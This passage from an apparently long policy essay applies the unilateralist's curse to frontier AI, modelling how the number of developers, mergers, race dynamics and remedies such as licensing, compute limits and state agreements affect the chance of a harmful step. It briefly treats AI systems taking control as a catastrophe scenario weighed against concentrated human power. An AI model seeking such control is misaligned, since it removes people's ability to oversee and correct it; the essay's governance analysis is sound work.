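Hornbein argues that people who act alone already face enough obstacles, including the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, lawsuits and prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add another. He thinks people widely understand the harms in fields that do call for caution, such as weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals add little to the danger there. On this view, anyone who opposes a risky step should argue from its specific harms.

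That is good advice when people agree about the harms, but AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Some of Hornbein's examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone wants the common good. Slaveholders and Nazi officials were not trying to help the people whom Tubman and Schindler saved. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly points out that most of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. Semmelweis is a better example, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, his hospital could have stopped the handwashing with little harm done.

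### Do the authors' replies succeed?

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes more than their failures, perhaps because the successes were larger but rarer. This point might correct a false impression of how often acting alone works, but it doesn't show that the total effect is bad. If nine people each do one unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, the world is 11 units better off. A more serious gap is that the record contains no unilateral step that destroyed civilization, and couldn't, because nobody would have survived to record one.

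They also suggest that other pressures toward conformity may have offset the curse. Suppose fear of punishment stops five people from acting unless their estimate of a step's value is above 2. There is then a 57.8% chance that at least one of them takes a good step worth +1, and a 0.7% chance that at least one takes a harmful step worth −1. The five are already too cautious, since the best threshold for five people in the earlier example was 1.13. If each of them raised their threshold by 1.13 to correct for the curse, the chance of the good step would fall to 8.0%.

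This reply shows that the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm. But it also means the principle helps only where the pressure to act is stronger than the pressure to conform. The working paper accepts that removing the curse while other biases remain could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think science may now have little bias against acting alone, because it rewards originality and being first. Frontier AI companies are probably similar, since they compete to release models early. Their employees face more pressure not to act alone, because revealing a company secret may end their careers.

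The working paper also suggests that past lone actors may have been irrational but lucky. Their many initiatives may have been one large bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed. That is possible, but it is hard to see what historical evidence could count against it.

In Ellsberg's case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote among a wider group, since many outsiders might have favored the leak. This avoids the awkward conclusion that he should not have leaked, but it lets a person who wants to act choose the voters. The Progressive's editors could have counted opponents of nuclear secrecy, while the government could have counted people who feared the spread of the bomb. The group needs a fixed membership rule, such as excluding people whose own conduct a disclosure would expose.

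A majority may also contain fewer independent judgments than it seems to. Another comment on Hornbein's essay describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that the first guru is wrong. The minority's agreement may then be better evidence than the majority's.

The replies therefore defend the theory of the curse better than they defend the principle of conformity as a policy. History doesn't disprove the curse, but it is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere.

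### Mistakes that people can undo

A narrower rule could depend on whether people can reverse a mistake. Suppose five people judge steps that are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and they make the same independent errors as before. The table gives the average gain per step.

| Who decides | Harm is permanent | People stop the harm after a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 0.21 | 0.47 |
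| One judge | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Letting anyone act is the worst arrangement when harm is permanent, but if people can stop the harm early, it beats relying on one judge and does almost as well as holding a vote, which takes time. So Hornbein is probably right about most of science and business, where others can reject a bad theory or stop buying a bad product.

People can misjudge what is reversible, though. Earlier rabbit populations had often died out on their own. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* recounts the attempts to control Austin's rabbits. Western Australia built a fence 3,256 kilometers long, but rabbits had entered the state before workers finished it. A virus killed huge numbers from 1950, until the survivors developed resistance. The same happened with a second virus, released in 1995. Australia still has at least 150 million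 feral rabbits.

### Armstrong's three conditions

Armstrong accepts the 2016 paper's argument but thinks institutions already manage many unilateralist situations. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but he doubts one would do so over the world's objections, because countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations. In markets, overconfidence is even useful, because society gains from the few new businesses that succeed, although most may be bad bets for their founders.

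He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of a rare disaster is the escape of a flu virus that researchers have made more dangerous. Those researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which work for ordinary research but may not work for extreme risks. His example of weak regulation is leaded gasoline, which did enormous harm because governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution.

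Frontier AI in late 2026 clearly meets two of these three conditions. It is new, and its developers warn of catastrophes for which there is no past data.

AI development only partly meets the condition about weak regulation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties, including by ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

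These laws go further than any Armstrong could cite in 2016. But neither requires a developer to get approval before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model, whereas a drug company must get a regulator's approval before it sells a drug. Amodei's November proposal would fill part of this gap by letting American regulators block such steps.

The protection the laws offer therefore depends on what the company does. If it sells a dangerous model as an online service, regulators may be able to stop the harm early. They can't stop it early once the company has published the weights, and they may not learn of a dangerous training run or internal use in time. The curse is a much stronger reason for restraint in those three cases than in an ordinary product launch.

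### Disclosing, refusing and building

Refusing alone is usually safer than building alone. If one of four developers wrongly refuses a step worth +1, at least one of the other three will still take it 99.6% of the time, and the developer that refused can change its mind. A refusal matters more when nobody else can act, as with a veto. Petrov's decision could have been a grave mistake if the missiles had been real, but Soviet ground radar would have detected them within minutes.

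Disclosure is harder to classify, because nobody can take back information once it is public. Its effect depends on what the information lets people do. Ellsberg's leak helped the public judge a war but did not let anyone build a weapon. The Progressive's article may have increased the number of governments able to build a hydrogen bomb, and the curse worsens as that number grows. An AI employee who reports skipped safety tests to a regulator brings more people into the decision, while one who publishes model weights lets more people act without consulting anyone.

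Employees can also limit what they disclose and to whom. Ellsberg first took his copies to members of Congress, and he kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers. Someone who reports a danger confidentially can still go public if the regulator does nothing. If the report is wrong, investigators can correct it before it does much damage.

The working paper gives another reason to protect such people, which is that a principle of conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could break up by withdrawing. Similarly, if four AI developers agreed to hide a serious incident, the public would benefit if one company or employee broke the agreement. A rule that stops any of the four from releasing a dangerous model alone should therefore leave each developer and its staff free to report danger alone.

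## How far the argument supports consolidation

Merging the frontier developers into one project would stop any of them from taking a dangerous step alone. At its best, it would also deal with all four reasons why the number of developers matters. One head would replace four, lowering the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 49.9% to 15.9% in the basic model. Attackers could no longer turn to the American company with the laxest security. The project could train fewer dangerous systems than four companies do, and its head could spend an extra year on testing without losing customers to a less careful rival.

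Supporters also doubt that regulation would work as an alternative. A regulator would have to write good rules for a technology that its makers barely understand, then enforce them against some of the world's richest companies. Even Forethought, whose analysis leans against centralizing, accepts that regulation may fail to slow the race between Western companies.

Some of the race models also support merging. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number, and that joint projects could make the remaining rivals less hostile. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms also mean more risk. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes one of the economists, Wioletta Dziuda, suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that each has the resources for both safety and progress.

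### Whom each proposal would leave outside

That case is strongest for a project that includes everyone able to take the dangerous step. Most proposals include far fewer.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers what would follow if the American government put AGI development under its direct control, and warns that a careless version could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The government could take control without nationalizing any company, by monopolizing the computing power that frontier training requires. Such a project would absorb or shut out Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, but not Chinese developers. The commission's stated aim was to race, so its program could still rush development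 even if it ended the rivalry among American companies.

A "CERN for AI" would include allies. It is named after the European particle physics laboratory, which states built together because its accelerators cost too much for any small country. The label covers very different plans, and a laboratory that only studied AI safety would not absorb any AI developers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a version that would train frontier models, led by the American government with partners such as the United Kingdom, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies he names include Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. He leaves out China because he thinks a joint project with it is neither feasible nor desirable, given the military value of AI and the risk of espionage.

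Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, and only then take over the remaining private and national projects, partly by getting first claim on the best chips. Until then, it could be a fifth frontier developer alongside the existing four. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 is 57.8%, so the partnership could raise the risk before reducing it.

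He ranks the partnership against a private project and a national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five of them, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. He compares the partnership with companies under strong commercial pressure, although he separately proposes rules that would restrain such companies. He also expects the American government to make the final decisions. Its allies could object or withdraw, which is a weaker check than a vote.

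In principle, only an international monopoly would leave nobody outside. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for one face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project as one possible condition for relaxing an agreement between states to limit AI, with everyone outside the project remaining under the original limits. According to the paper, such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single member state. In practice, a global project would still leave out states that refused to join and anyone who trained a model in secret.

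### Why partial mergers matter

How much merging the four American companies would reduce the risk depends on the step in question. Suppose the step needs only a model as good as the best one from nine months ago, so six Chinese developers could take it too. The merger would then reduce the number of independent judges from ten to seven, and the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 would fall only from 82.2% to 70.2%.

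If China also merged its developers, two national projects would remain and the chance would fall to 29.2%, but they would probably race each other. The table compares the basic model with two race models. The figures for Polborn's model assume that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that the contest strongly favors the most powerful technology (α = 3). The figures for Armstrong and colleagues' model assume that no team knows anyone's capability, that a rival's win is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and that capability matters as much as skipping precautions (μ = 1).

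| Independent projects | Basic model: somebody takes a harmful step | Polborn: catastrophe | Armstrong and colleagues: disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 82.2% | 2.6% | 90% |
| Four | 49.9% | 5.2% | 75% |
| Two | 29.2% | 6.7% | 50% |
| One | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |

The columns measure different things, so only the direction of change within each column matters. In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe more than doubles when ten projects merge into two, and only the final merger into a single project reduces it. In the other two models, every merger reduces the risk. The zeros in the last row exclude the mistakes that a lone project can make, which have a probability of 15.9% in the basic model.

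National projects may also be more hostile to each other than companies are, which could cancel the benefit of having fewer of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, four companies that each regard a rival's win as half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5) face a 50% chance of disaster. If they merge into two national projects that each regard the other's win as being as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the chance is still 50%.

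Such hostility is plausible. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Merging companies into two national champions could therefore be worse than leaving them separate, even if it removes several developers that might be too optimistic about the risks.

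### Racing at home and with China

In an analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western AI project with several, mostly treating "Western" as American. They expect consolidation to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain companies that stay separate. A merger would also end some useful competition, since rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

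They are less sure how a merger would affect the race with China. A merged project could pool its computing power and move faster, which could be worse for safety, but a longer lead over China would let it slow down later, when its systems became most dangerous. Suppose separate American companies would reach dangerous capabilities in 30 months and China in 39. If pooling saves the Americans six months, their lead grows from nine months to fifteen.

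The extra lead disappears if China responds by merging its own developers and also saves six months. Bureaucracy or a lack of new ideas could slow the American project, and China could try to slow it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The project might also fail to use its lead, because leaders who justified the merger as a way to beat China may find it politically hard to pause when the project is close to finishing.

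Rendall and colleagues raise a similar problem with a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't start a preventive war and that the American government would care enough about safety to make that trade. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

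Timing is also a problem. One reader of Forethought's analysis objected that most of the danger depends on how capable AI systems are rather than on the date. In the example, the merged project gains six months of lead after reaching the dangerous level, but it reaches that level six months sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. This is worthwhile only if safety researchers can learn more from six months of working with very capable systems than from six months of work beforehand.

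Hadshar and Davidson are also undecided about information security, though they think the government could secure several companies. A critic replied that the weakest company would still set the level of protection, and that more projects mean more people who can leak secrets. A common security standard would deal with the problem of the weakest company but not with the larger number of people who can leak.

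### Concentrated power as a cost

Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralizing mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now.

The public would probably also lose access to the best AI. Competing companies try to sell better systems to more people for less money. A monopoly has less reason to do so and could keep its most capable systems for itself, which would widen the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's.

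The project would also become closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to four. The government and its only project would depend on each other, which would make each less likely to restrain the other. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. These are drawbacks even if nobody attempts a coup, because fewer people would make ordinary decisions about a very powerful technology.

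A merger also makes safety depend on who runs the project. The figure of 15.9% for a lone judge assumes that the project's head judges risks as well as an ordinary developer. If the head's errors are twice the usual size, the project takes a step worth −1 in 30.9% of cases, slightly more often than when two ordinary developers can each act. If the head instead overrates such steps by one standard deviation, the project takes the step in 50% of cases. That is about the same as for four ordinary developers, so merging four developers under this head would concentrate power without making the harmful step less likely.

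A government could design the project to have less power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one that does only pretraining and safety testing and must give several private companies access to models near the frontier. Those companies could adapt the models and compete to sell them. One project would then decide whether to do the riskiest training, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The law could also restrict the project's right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

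Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen any plan they consider nearly robust enough to stop such a powerful project from ignoring these limits.

### A tentative verdict and the replies to it

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear, and their best guess is that it is probably bad. They think it would greatly increase the risks from concentrated power and do little to prevent AI systems from taking control. They also expect the government to be able to regulate and secure several companies reasonably well. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about each point.

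Supporters of consolidation reply that the analysis gives too little weight to the risk of losing control of AI. If AI systems take power, it no longer matters how people had divided it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their critics do, and they haven't modeled the tradeoff.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends on the original risk of losing control. Suppose a merger cuts that risk by 30% of its original level but adds four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk is 10%, the merger removes three points of risk and adds four, so it does slightly more harm than good. If the original risk is 40%, it removes twelve points and adds four, so it is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is about 13%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median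 estimate was below this, at 5%, and the mean was above it, at 16.2%, so researchers would probably disagree about whether this hypothetical merger was worthwhile.

Hadshar and Davidson would assume that merging cuts the risk by less than the 30% used here. A person who thinks a dictatorship would be only half as bad as losing control would favor the merger once the original risk exceeded about 7%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people's widely differing estimates of AI risk, and from how bad they think a dictatorship would be compared with losing control, which is a moral question that no model can settle.

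Some critics question the value of pluralism itself, since few people would want many independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction. Another critic thinks centralizing would greatly slow AI progress, which would help anyone who wants more time for safety. The historical support for that prediction is uncertain. The Manhattan Project plainly sped up work on the atomic bomb, but the West had done little such work before it. Fusion research is said to have slowed after funding went mainly to one reactor design, though the physics and the available materials may better explain the delay.

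Rising costs favor fewer developers, but they needn't reduce the number to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also work closely with AI companies through contracts and partnerships without merging them. Both points count against the argument some people make that centralization is inevitable, and that people should therefore concentrate on designing a good single project.

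A leading company could still pull so far ahead that it became a monopoly on its own. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would spread power, but it would also give more companies capable models, which would make a harmful step more likely if those models were already dangerous.

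Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. The basic model supports this view, since one project is much safer than four unregulated companies if a good judge runs it, but not if the judge is sufficiently optimistic.

### Remedies that keep developers separate

Several remedies would leave the companies independent. The table shows which of the four mechanisms each one addresses, with consolidation for comparison.

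| Remedy | Lone optimist | Weak safeguards | Many chances of an accident | Rivalry | Enforcement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of training, internal use and release | Yes | Yes, if good safeguards are a condition | Yes, if the regulator refuses some runs | Partly | A regulator that can stop a run or release |
| Common minimum standards | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Tests, inspections and penalties |
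| Mandatory outside audits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A legal right of access and independent pay |
| Liability | Little | Partly | Partly | Partly | Courts and compulsory insurance |
| Limits on computing power | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Chip records and data-center inspections |
| Verified agreement between states | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Yes | Inspections and a penalty for cheating |
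| One American project | Only at home | Only at home | If it runs fewer systems | Only at home | Control of chips or a ban on domestic rivals |
| International monopoly | Yes | Yes | If it runs fewer systems | Yes | Worldwide detection of secret training |

Licensing comes closest to having a merger's effect on the lone optimist. Belfield proposes that regulators eventually require advance approval for frontier training runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central body whose approval developers would need before training a much more capable model.

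Suppose any of four developers can take a step worth −1, but only with the approval of one regulator, who judges as well as they do and makes independent errors. The step goes ahead only if at least one developer and the regulator both misjudge it, which happens 7.9% of the time. The regulator approves a step worth +1 in 84.1% of cases, and at least one developer almost always wants to take it. Under these assumptions, licensing allows half as many harmful steps as a single unregulated project and about as many good ones.

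The regulator's errors may not be independent of the companies' errors, because it would probably rely on their tests. But if it decides once for everyone, the chance of a harmful step can't exceed its own error rate of 15.9%, the same as for the single project. A consolidated project could also have an outside regulator, which would reduce the chance of a harmful step to 2.5%, but only 70.8% of good steps would go ahead. The regulator would also need to be independent of the government that owned the project.

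Common minimum standards suit weakest-link risks better, and they could lead companies to take precautions that none would take alone. The strictest security can mean windowless rooms, intrusive vetting and no personal devices at work. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive staff away, so companies are unlikely to adopt such measures unless the government requires and helps their competitors to adopt them too.

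Outside audits make the other remedies easier to enforce, because an auditor can assure each company that its rivals are keeping their promises. But a company that disagrees with an audit's findings can ignore them unless a regulator has the power to act on them.

Liability reduces the temptation to cut corners if the company expects to pay for the damage. It has little effect on an optimist, who expects no damage. It is also a weaker deterrent when the harm is larger than the company's wealth. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $20 billion. A company with $200 billion to lose expects to pay only $2 billion. If it wrongly puts the chance at 0.1%, it expects to pay $200 million, a hundredth of the true expected harm. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to check the estimate, but no insurer could pay for a civilization-ending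 catastrophe.

Limits on computing power reduce the number of dangerous training runs, whoever conducts them. Belfield argues that they are relatively easy to enforce because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. Each controlled good used in nuclear technology, by contrast, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He suggests inspections, along with reports from the largest data centers. One way to check is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

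Such limits could weaken over time. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Tight limits can also backfire by leaving companies less computing power for safety, which may happen in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model when there are few rivals. A limit on the size of training runs would probably avoid some of this problem if companies could still use spare computing power for safety research.

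An agreement between states is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the race with China. Belfield proposes an international agency to check national rules, with a ban on selling advanced chips to countries that don't comply. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze a bargain that could enforce itself, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is moderate. Merging all American developers could help or hurt such an agreement, depending on whether it moved the gap into or out of that range.

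An international monopoly would need much of the same enforcement as a common limit on separate developers. Inspectors would have to find secret training runs anywhere in the world, and if they could do that, they could also check whether separate developers were respecting the limit. A monopoly would be easier to verify because any large run outside it would break the rule, whereas under a common limit inspectors would also have to establish what each permitted run was doing.

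The unilateralist's curse and weakest-link risk justify common control over a few dangerous decisions more clearly than they justify common ownership. A licensing body with strong minimum standards could provide that control domestically while leaving the companies separate, so they could still check one another. Consolidation becomes more attractive if regulators can't understand or restrain the companies, or if allowing each company even one training run would mean too many runs.

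### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments have mostly adopted the milder kinds of rules. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an enforceable minimum standard, but neither it nor California's law requires developers to get a license before training a model.

The American federal government had moved away from binding rules. Executive Order 14110 required companies to share safety test results for large models, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 and the government's review of advanced models are voluntary. Amodei's November proposal would amount to licensing, but it was one company leader's plan, not a law.

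China's proposed export licenses would not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it inside China.

None of these measures would merge developers. Public projects have attracted some interest, but they can add a developer instead of replacing one. According to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering in 2024 up to €100 billion for AI research inspired by CERN. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a publicly supported approach to AI development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve outcomes by encouraging private rivals to be more careful. In the basic model, a public project would help only if it replaced another developer or influenced the others' decisions. Otherwise, it would add a fifth independent judge that could make the mistake.

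U.S. trade policy has made later controls harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But with chips already in Chinese data centers, inspectors would have more to track under an agreement, and a Western project would have less power to keep others from training frontier models.
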